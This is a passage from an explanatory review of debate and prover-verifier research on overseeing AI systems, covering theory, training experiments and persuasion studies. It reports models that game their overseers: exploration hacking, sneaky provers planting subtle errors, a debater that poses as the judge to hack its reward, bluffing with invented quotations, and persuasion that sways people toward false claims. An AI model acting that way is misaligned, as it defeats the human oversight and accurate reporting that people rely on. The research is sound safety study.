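The actual Alice therefore earns at most (1 − w)h + 2εh, which must be within εh of h − 2εh. So w is less than 5ε, and Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. If ε is 0.01, that is more than 95 per cent of them.

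This is an average over questions, so it implies little about any one of them. It also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Alice can commit first because her honest strategy works against any Bob. But the Bob in the soundness proof consists largely of calls to one particular Alice, so he can be constructed only after her strategy is fixed. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a Bob who has had time to respond.

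The tolerances are very small. With five splits and a ρ of 4, h is 1/4,096. If ε is 0.01, each player must be within about 0.0000024 of its best possible score, even though the judge's check alone can change the score by almost 1. Bob's size grows in proportion to 1/η², which is about 170 billion here. It also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor has 55 digits when q is 60, so the method is efficient only when q is small.

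### A version that works question by question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of the corrected paper's six authors, removes some of these weaknesses. In its protocol, Alice answers every subclaim and Bob gives no probabilities. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is more fragile than the agreed ρ allows, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. The judge checks the last subclaim.

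In the knee example, suppose Alice claims that 40 studies support her but the conclusion is false. At least ten of the 40 claims must then be false, so if Bob picks one at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one. For other rules, he solves a standard optimisation problem to find how often to pick each subclaim, and his chance is at least 1/ρ at each split and at least 1/ρᵈ over d splits.

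The following table gives this minimum chance for five splits when every split has the same structure.

| Argument at each split | ρ | Chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| The same, plus one premise that has to be true | 5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million |
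| 100 steps, all of which have to be correct | 100 | 1 in 10 billion |

With a ρ of 4, the developers would need about 4,700 debates to catch a false answer with 99 per cent probability. Checking every branch would take 60⁵ checks, or about 778 million.

The guarantee covers each question separately, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both players, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for this class of problems can do much better if it only asks the judge questions. Any such protocol needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. A better protocol would have to do more than question the judge, for example by using knowledge of how he reaches his answers, but Li and colleagues doubt this would work with human judgment.

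### Correct arguments that the game rejects

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, was impressed by the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is. She had always seen it as a problem of completeness. One can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw, but this also excludes many correct arguments that are hard to distinguish from flawed ones. Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct.

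Barnes also read the 2025 definition as ruling out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but each premise that has to be true adds 1 to ρ, as in the second row of the table.

This also bears on an objection in the research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, where the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, Alice might first take "does as well" to mean "leaves the patient in no more pain after a year". If this reading is wrong, all 60 studies answer the wrong question. One such point raises ρ only from 4 to 5, but an argument with 30 of them would become infeasible after a few splits.

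No one knows how often people can find stable arguments in practice. Barnes suspected that the honest debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also mentioned a counterexample, a model that has learned to translate a language without any parallel texts. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly without having a compact argument for the translation that a person could follow.

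The agreed rule can also be wrong. If all 60 studies recruited patients from the same three clinics, a majority of them is weaker evidence than it seems, even if the judge assesses every study correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

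Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have the same abilities, as copies of one model would, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or its context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate away from flaws that only she can see.

### When the judge is wrong at the end

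All these proofs assume the judge answers the last subclaim correctly, but over thousands of debates even rare mistakes matter. Suppose the developers run the 4,700 debates above and reject Alice's answer if the judge ever contradicts her. If the judge makes a random mistake once in a thousand checks, they will reject an honest Alice more than 99 per cent of the time. They could instead count how often the judge contradicts her, but the minimum rate for a dishonest Alice, one in 1,024, is close to the judge's error rate.

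A majority vote can remove most random mistakes but not systematic ones, which the debaters can look for. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner gave the example of people who always rate gloomy statements as improbable. Alice can then word a true subclaim gloomily. If Bob rates it as likely, the judge will contradict him. If he anticipates this and rates it as unlikely, his estimate may no longer fit the one he gave for the larger claim, and Alice is rewarded for the inconsistency. Irving agreed that such a bias can defeat the method. Even a debate that explored every branch would then give the wrong answer, so no rule for choosing branches would help.

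He had proposed a partial remedy a month earlier, while at UK AISI, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Suppose people are wrong on at most 1 per cent of questions, but nobody knows which. Bob may then select up to 1 per cent of all questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument that survived any set of errors within that limit. To keep Bob from changing his selection, the developers would save a copy of him at the start and ask the copy about each question. They would also test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't select too many.

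The remedy depends on which questions the 1 per cent error rate covers. People might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally encounter, while trained debaters ask almost only questions from that 1 per cent. The developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer 99 per cent of those correctly.

A commenter worried, conversely, that Bob might have too much power. Questions about knees are far less than 1 per cent of all questions people ask, so Bob could mark all of them and no argument about this patient would survive. The commenter also asked how to measure the error rate without correct answers to compare with. The reply was that larger teams with more time could provide somewhat better answers, or that developers could raise the allowance until useful work became impossible and then lower it a little. The second method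 sets the allowance by what Alice can tolerate, which may be less than the judge's real error rate.

Research on related methods gives some reason to take these errors seriously. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier oversight experiments in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found that the positive results probably came partly from facts the human evaluators knew and the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Bowkis and colleagues add that training pressure concentrates a model's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

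*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human error in its guarantee for a single model that answers a user's challenges. Each application needs a limit on how often a check passes a false claim and a limit on how often the person carries out the check wrongly. This makes the assumption about human error explicit, but someone still has to measure both rates.

### Training that stops short

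The theorems describe players near equilibrium, which a model might never reach. A model could also avoid giving its best answers so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. UK AISI lists finding a protocol that prevents exploration hacking as an open problem.

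In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full attempt to train models on the protocol. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and estimator both started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models stood in for the judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth.

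Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover remained close to the model it started from, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near one half.

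Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory, but they attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to scale. Their evidence doesn't separate these explanations, because all the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the stand-in judge gave noisy answers. The rewards also differed from those in the published protocol. The estimator learned from the stand-in judge's verdicts on the subclaims, whereas in the protocol the judge checks only the last subclaim and Bob's payoff is the opposite of Alice's.

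The experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, then training both players together, and adding hidden flaws only once that training is stable.

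## Prover-verifier games and the order of play

Prover-estimator debate protects the judge by asking him only one small question at the end. In a prover-verifier game, developers instead train the judge, a model called the verifier, by rewarding it for being right.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. A more capable model, the prover, sees the question and sends the verifier one message. The verifier then gives v, its probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is the log loss on the true answer, and the prover's loss is −ln v.

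The prover always argues that the answer is yes, so it helps the verifier when the answer is yes and tries to fool it when the answer is no. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a correct yes, and sound if no prover can convince it of an incorrect yes.

In market making, the predictor is instead trained to minimise log loss on the judge's final verdict. Suppose a story about a miraculous recovery persuades 70 per cent of the patients who hear it to have an operation that none of them needs. A predictor trained on their verdicts should forecast 0.7 whenever the story comes up, and further training will not change that forecast. A verifier trained on the true answers learns to ignore the story, but someone has to know those answers during training.

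### Who commits first

Suppose half the patients at a clinic need an operation. The prover can either show each patient's scan, which it can't forge, or give the same reassuring speech about everyone. The verifier estimates the probability that a patient needs the operation. It can look for a scan that shows damage, answering 0.99 if it sees one and 0.01 otherwise, or ignore the prover and always answer 0.5. The table simplifies an example from a proof by Anil and colleagues and shows average losses, so lower numbers are better.

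| | Verifier looks for a damaged scan | Verifier always says 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover shows the scan | Verifier 0.01, prover 2.31 | Verifier 0.69, prover 0.69 |
| Prover gives the speech | Verifier 2.31, prover 4.61 | Verifier 0.69, prover 0.69 |

If the verifier commits first, it should look for scans. The prover's best response is then to show them, because 2.31 is less than 4.61. As a result, the verifier is nearly always right.

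If the prover commits first, it has to consider how the verifier will respond. If it commits to showing scans, the verifier will look at them, and the prover's loss is 2.31. If it commits to the speech, the verifier's best response is to output 0.5, and the prover's loss is only 0.69. The prover therefore gives the speech, and the verifier learns nothing about any patient. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

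If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, one equilibrium is for the prover to show scans and the verifier to check them. Another is for the prover to give the speech and the verifier to always output 0.5. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone in the second equilibrium, because a verifier that looked for scans would find none, and a verifier that always outputs 0.5 would not respond to scans if the prover showed them.

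The prover prefers the speech because log loss penalizes a firm rejection so heavily. Half the patients in this clinic need the operation, so an accurate verifier's probabilities average 0.5 whatever the prover sends. If the prover's reward were v, the scan and the speech would earn it the same on average.

The result also depends on when the players learn which case they face. Anil and colleagues compare all eight possible orders.

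| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, case | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Verifier, case, prover | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both players together, then the case | A complete and sound rule is an equilibrium, but so is ignoring the prover |
| Prover, verifier, case | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Any of the four orders in which the verifier chooses after seeing the case | The verifier needs no rule for checking |

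In the last row, the verifier can adopt a rule for that one case, such as "always say yes", and never has to read the message. The good results in the first two rows assume that a complete and sound rule exists and that the verifier can follow it.

The player who commits first makes a choice that allows for how the other will adapt to it. This is separate from the order of speaking, since the prover always speaks before the verifier answers. Anil and colleagues show the effect of commitment order with a prover that sees a 0 or a 1 and can either report it truthfully or send a neutral symbol. If the prover treats the verifier as fixed at each step of training, and the verifier learns much faster than the prover, the prover learns to report every 1. If the prover allows for the verifier's later adjustments, it learns to send only neutral symbols. This result gives some support, from a different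 game, to Hubinger's wish for an adversary that treats the predictor as fixed.

### A forecast that comes before the argument

In market making, the predictor states its forecast before the adversary chooses an argument. The forecast is only a single number, so this differs from the favourable order in prover-verifier games, where the verifier first commits to a rule that covers every possible message.

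For the patient whose final verdict can range from 0.6 to 0.9 when one argument remains, a predictor that learns only from past verdicts settles at the midpoint, 0.75. A predictor that allowed for the adversary's response would do better to forecast 0.749, because the adversary would then always argue for 0.9, which is slightly further away than 0.6. This would steer the patient to the verdict that gives the predictor a lower loss, and its average loss would fall from 0.56 to 0.40. However, its forecast would be too low every time, and the patient would be as easy to persuade as before.

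Having the judge commit to a rule would help more. Suppose the patient decides in advance to finish at 0.99 if someone shows him a scan with damage and at 0.01 otherwise. Stories about quick recoveries no longer affect him. But if his scan shows damage, a market-making adversary will show him the scan in only half the runs, as with Shah's coins. A prover that always argued for the operation would show it every time, so the speaker also needs a fixed side.

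### Looking for a tell

A verifier can score well in training without learning to check anything, for example if the prover words its true claims differently from its false ones. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further against it and by searching directly for the messages most likely to make it accept.

In one prover-verifier game, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 image contained a blue plus sign, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. If there wasn't one, it sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. The frozen verifier rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99 per cent of those found by direct search. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer, accepted every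 false claim.

These figures come from the best of four training runs. The researchers also chose when to stop training based on how well the verifier resisted the direct search attack, so this attack was not a fully independent test.

### Language models and hurried checkers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI scaled the game up to models from the GPT-4 family. The models solved school maths problems with known answers. The aim was to make their solutions legible, meaning easy for a reader to check. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

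Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier started afresh and learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover also started afresh and trained against that verifier, which stayed fixed. Half the time its instructions were to be helpful, and it earned rewards for convincing, correct solutions. The other half, its instructions were to be sneaky, and it earned rewards for convincing, incorrect ones.

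Fixing the verifier while the prover adapts loosely imitates a game in which the verifier commits first. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one, to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade a boy had left, included speculation about his relatives. In round 3, a solution to a problem about painting 1,150 square feet had one division error. At 400 square feet per gallon, the job takes 2.875 gallons, but the solution gave 3.25, which rounded up to four gallons instead of three. The verifier had scored both solutions highly.

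When the reward put a correct answer from the helpful role, or an incorrect one from the sneaky role, ahead of being convincing, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to tell apart by style. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. Their preferred reward penalised every solution that was less convincing than average, whatever its answer. With it, a small model could barely tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by the last round.

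The verifier's size mattered too. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds when it had the same compute as the prover, possibly because the sneaky prover could simulate the verifier's mistakes.

To find out whether people benefited, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end they judged these about as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained prover got many more problems right. The paper plots the contractors' accuracy without stating percentages. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier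 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained provers.

People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round in a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, because its ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the fall, but practice can't, since it should have improved accuracy in later rounds. If the fall is real, people share some of the small verifier's weaknesses. Unlike the contractors, the verifier trains on each round's tricks, so the game can make the verifier harder to fool while making the prover better at fooling people.

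### The cost in correct answers

OpenAI reports that training the helpful prover improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for training for correctness alone.

Kirchner and colleagues thought the loss might come from using one text as both the prover's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two. They trained a solver only to get the answer right, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right, and the translator's versions were right 56.9 per cent of the time. A single prover, trained with a method similar to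 OpenAI's, got only 22.3 per cent. The separation may not explain the whole gap, because the single prover also had no room to reason before writing its proof.

Kim and Lee did not measure whether people found the translations easier to check. The solver also got 43 per cent of the problems wrong. The faithful translator then has to defend a wrong answer, and the reader depends on the verifier to reject it.

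### Attacks that were not in the training

Kirchner and colleagues trained three new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers. One used the reward from the main training. The other two used rewards absent from that training: the one that put incorrectness first, and one for being convincing regardless of the answer. All three generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. None of them managed within 8,000 steps to fool verifiers from after the initial round that had a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth, as in the main experiment, remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

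In a variant of the training, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for being convincing. The verifiers became harder for such provers to fool, but only sometimes became more robust to provers trained with the helpful-and-sneaky rewards. The pilot found no significant change in people's accuracy.

Kim and Lee's sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee did not test other attacks. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) explores a simpler defence, training models on cases where persuasion had changed their answers. Before any defence, GPT-4o-mini had a robustness score of 60.1 per cent and a small Llama model 9.1 per cent. Instructing the models to keep their correct answers raised the score by up to 56.3 percentage points, but this was not a reliable defence. The training cases came from all the study's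 persuasion conditions, so a test under the same conditions would not show how the models handle a new kind of attack. A model trained only on such cases might also learn to ignore arguments altogether. Kirchner's verifiers could not gain from ignoring arguments, because they had to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones.

For some problems, people can write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes Self-Proving Models, a system in which a fixed procedure checks each answer and must be sound against every prover. With a learned verifier, researchers can only try the attacks they think of, and Kirchner and colleagues did not try the standard ones that exploit access to a model's inner workings.

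### Questions without an answer key

In Kirchner's game, the developers need the right answers to correct the verifier and to reward the provers, since a sneaky prover succeeds only if its convincing answer is wrong. If they use human verdicts instead, any argument that fools people counts as correct, and the verifier becomes a predictor like the one in market making. Kirchner and colleagues mention a similar game as future work, in which a prover tries to convince the verifier of yes and of no in turn. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) develops other ways for a verifier to interact with one or more provers and tests them on a graph puzzle and on checking code.

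Parts of the method work without an answer key. Developers can freeze a judge model, train a stronger speaker against it, and record which arguments change its verdict. They can also keep old arguments in the training mix so that the judge doesn't forget them. But without the right answer, they can't tell whether an argument that changed the verdict misled the judge or corrected it.

Known answers can also be scarcer than they seem. A hospital can record how each patient did after surgery, but not how the same patient would have done with exercises instead. A trial measures the average difference between two groups, which may not apply to a particular patient's knee.

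Developers could instead train a prover on questions with known answers and hope that its habits, such as setting out each step for a weak reader, carry over to harder questions. Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset and did not test this, though they think more varied training could help. They expect the method to be less useful where people can't put their reasons into words, as when they recognise a face.

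*Trust but Verify* (2026) skips the training and has existing models play prover and verifier on expert questions. The verifier's verdict determines whether the system gives or withholds its answer. Checking whether the system withheld the answers it should have still requires an answer key.

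## What experiments with model and human judges show

When developers have no answer key, they can train only on the judge's verdict, so it matters how much a skilled speaker can sway that verdict. The simplest experiments measure this with one persuader and no opponent.

### One speaker and no reply

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

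The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

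| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

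The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at detecting inaccuracy, as their sense that a persuader had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

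Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A predictor trained on opinions at the end of a conversation would therefore learn to forecast views that people mostly don't keep. The study tracked changes of opinion on questions with no answer key, so it didn't measure accuracy. It also didn't test whether a new argument would have reversed the change, and the AI models followed instructions without being trained against the participants.

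*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested whether a model could persuade people of claims that the researchers expected to be false. They used a jailbroken model, meaning one whose safeguards they had disabled or bypassed, and reported that talking to it raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1).

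When the same model argued against a theory instead, the average effect was about as large in the opposite direction. Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing the largest changes. 16 per cent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. This directly measures how far one speaker can mislead people, but again nobody answered the speaker.

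### Debate against a single adviser

Researchers usually test whether an opponent protects the judge from being misled by comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which the experimenter chooses so that it is wrong half the time. The judge can often ask questions before deciding. In debate, a second adviser argues for the other answer. The researchers compare how often judges are right in each setting.

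In the usual form of consultancy, a judge who always sides with the consultant is right half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this setup can make consultancy look artificially weak, because the consultant has to defend answers it would not have chosen. If a model would be right 80 per cent of the time when choosing its own answer, a judge who simply believed it would be right just as often. Debate could therefore beat the usual form of consultancy and still be worse than asking the model. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison because the consultant chooses its own answer.

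### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Many of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues used it in 2022 with human debaters and human judges who did not have full access to the text. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with skilled human debaters, who could read the passage and quote from it to judges who couldn't read it. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the errors in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 was the debater.

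*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and again hid the passage from the judge. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time after debates, compared with 48 per cent when they saw only the question and the possible answers. For human judges, the figures were 88 and 60 per cent. The researchers also optimised the debaters against a judge by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were stronger.

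*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. On tasks where the judge could see all the evidence, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the benefit in the earlier experiments probably came from debaters quoting useful passages that the judge could not otherwise see.

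Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters on pairs of better and worse speeches, with a separately trained model as the judge. The judge could see only the parts of the passage that debaters quoted, and it became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. According to Recchia and colleagues, the strongest consultancy version that Arnesen and colleagues compared was double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser responds to the other. This suggests that hearing both cases matters more to such a judge than hearing one side refute the other.

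All five projects measured accuracy, but none used a new argument to try to overturn a verdict the judge had already reached.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite in each role. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

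Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from the mainstream judges, whose accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent after debate and fell from 63.4 to about 56 per cent after consultancy. The sceptics became more accurate with both methods, and the difference between the methods was not significant for them.

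The judges answered before and after each session, so the results also show how often they kept a correct answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 49 per cent of the time. Among mainstream judges whose first answer was correct, about 36 per cent switched to a wrong answer after consultancy and about 13 per cent did so after debate. The presence of an opponent therefore helped protect correct answers during the session. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether this protection lasted when someone later spoke to the judge alone, and they did not train the debaters to win.

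In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each, without training against the judges.

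Debate raised judges' accuracy significantly, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). However, the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The percentages correspond to 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which gives a gap in final accuracy of about nine points with a standard error of nearly eight. The evidence that debate improved on the judges' first answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

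### What happened when judges kept talking

In another part of the experiment, Carro and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a new argument. After reading a debate and giving a verdict, some judges discussed the question in groups of two to four people. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Other judges discussed the question with two language models that took opposite sides. These judges' accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which was not a significant change.

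These averages don't show that individual verdicts were robust. If five judges switch to the right answer and five switch away from it, the average stays the same. Also, nobody chose the arguments in these discussions for their power to overturn a verdict.

For model judges, Carro and colleagues did report how often individual verdicts changed. They instructed three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about the topic, showed them a debate, and then had them discuss it. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. Many of these verdicts were fragile even though each judge had already read both sides.

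The judges seem to have responded more to how many other judges disagreed with them than to which answer was right. A judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while one who was alone in holding a wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, where minority judges gave up right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time. A market-making game that used copies of one model as its judge might therefore produce verdicts that depend on which view was more common among the copies.

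### Why debate helps some model judges

The debates themselves also had mixed effects on model judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop was not quite significant, and a small Gemma model fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was right. They compared this setup with open consultancy. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

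Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. Where it helped, it did so mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony and summarise it. That debate helps under these conditions is a plausible hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

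Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference and that a single critique gave most of the benefit. This fits the result for double consultancy. But they did not train their speakers against the judge, and refutation might matter more against speakers that have learned to exploit it.

### Optimising the speakers against the judge

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this using little compute in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer chose, from up to 20 solutions, the one most convincing to a weaker model judge.

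On programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, choosing solutions in this way made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference to accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and visual puzzles but hurt with proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and picking from existing samples can't reveal tricks that a model would learn only through long training.

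Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, carried out that training on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, and a weaker model, acting as judge, voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique before the vote, and his reward was the share of votes against her. One model learned both roles. The researchers never updated the judge, and in the main comparison they used the answer key only to measure the results.

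Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with Bob, 72.6 per cent without him, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained her on the answer key. The peak was only slightly higher with Bob than without him, but accuracy also stayed near it instead of collapsing, which matters because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

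This worked only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that players will learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them. Shorter messages also removed the AI's lead over human debaters in Hackenburg's experiments, so the amount of text may sway both people and models. However, a limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error.

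The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which had to answer in under 50 words without reasoning first. Bob learned to bluff with invented quotations and false claims that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge, so refutation did matter when the judge was weak and the speakers had learned to exploit it.

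Defending the truth was not easy, however. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, whichever verdict that was. Bob improved only slowly. The difficulty was in persuading the judge, since Bob had learned in another run to classify the solutions accurately.

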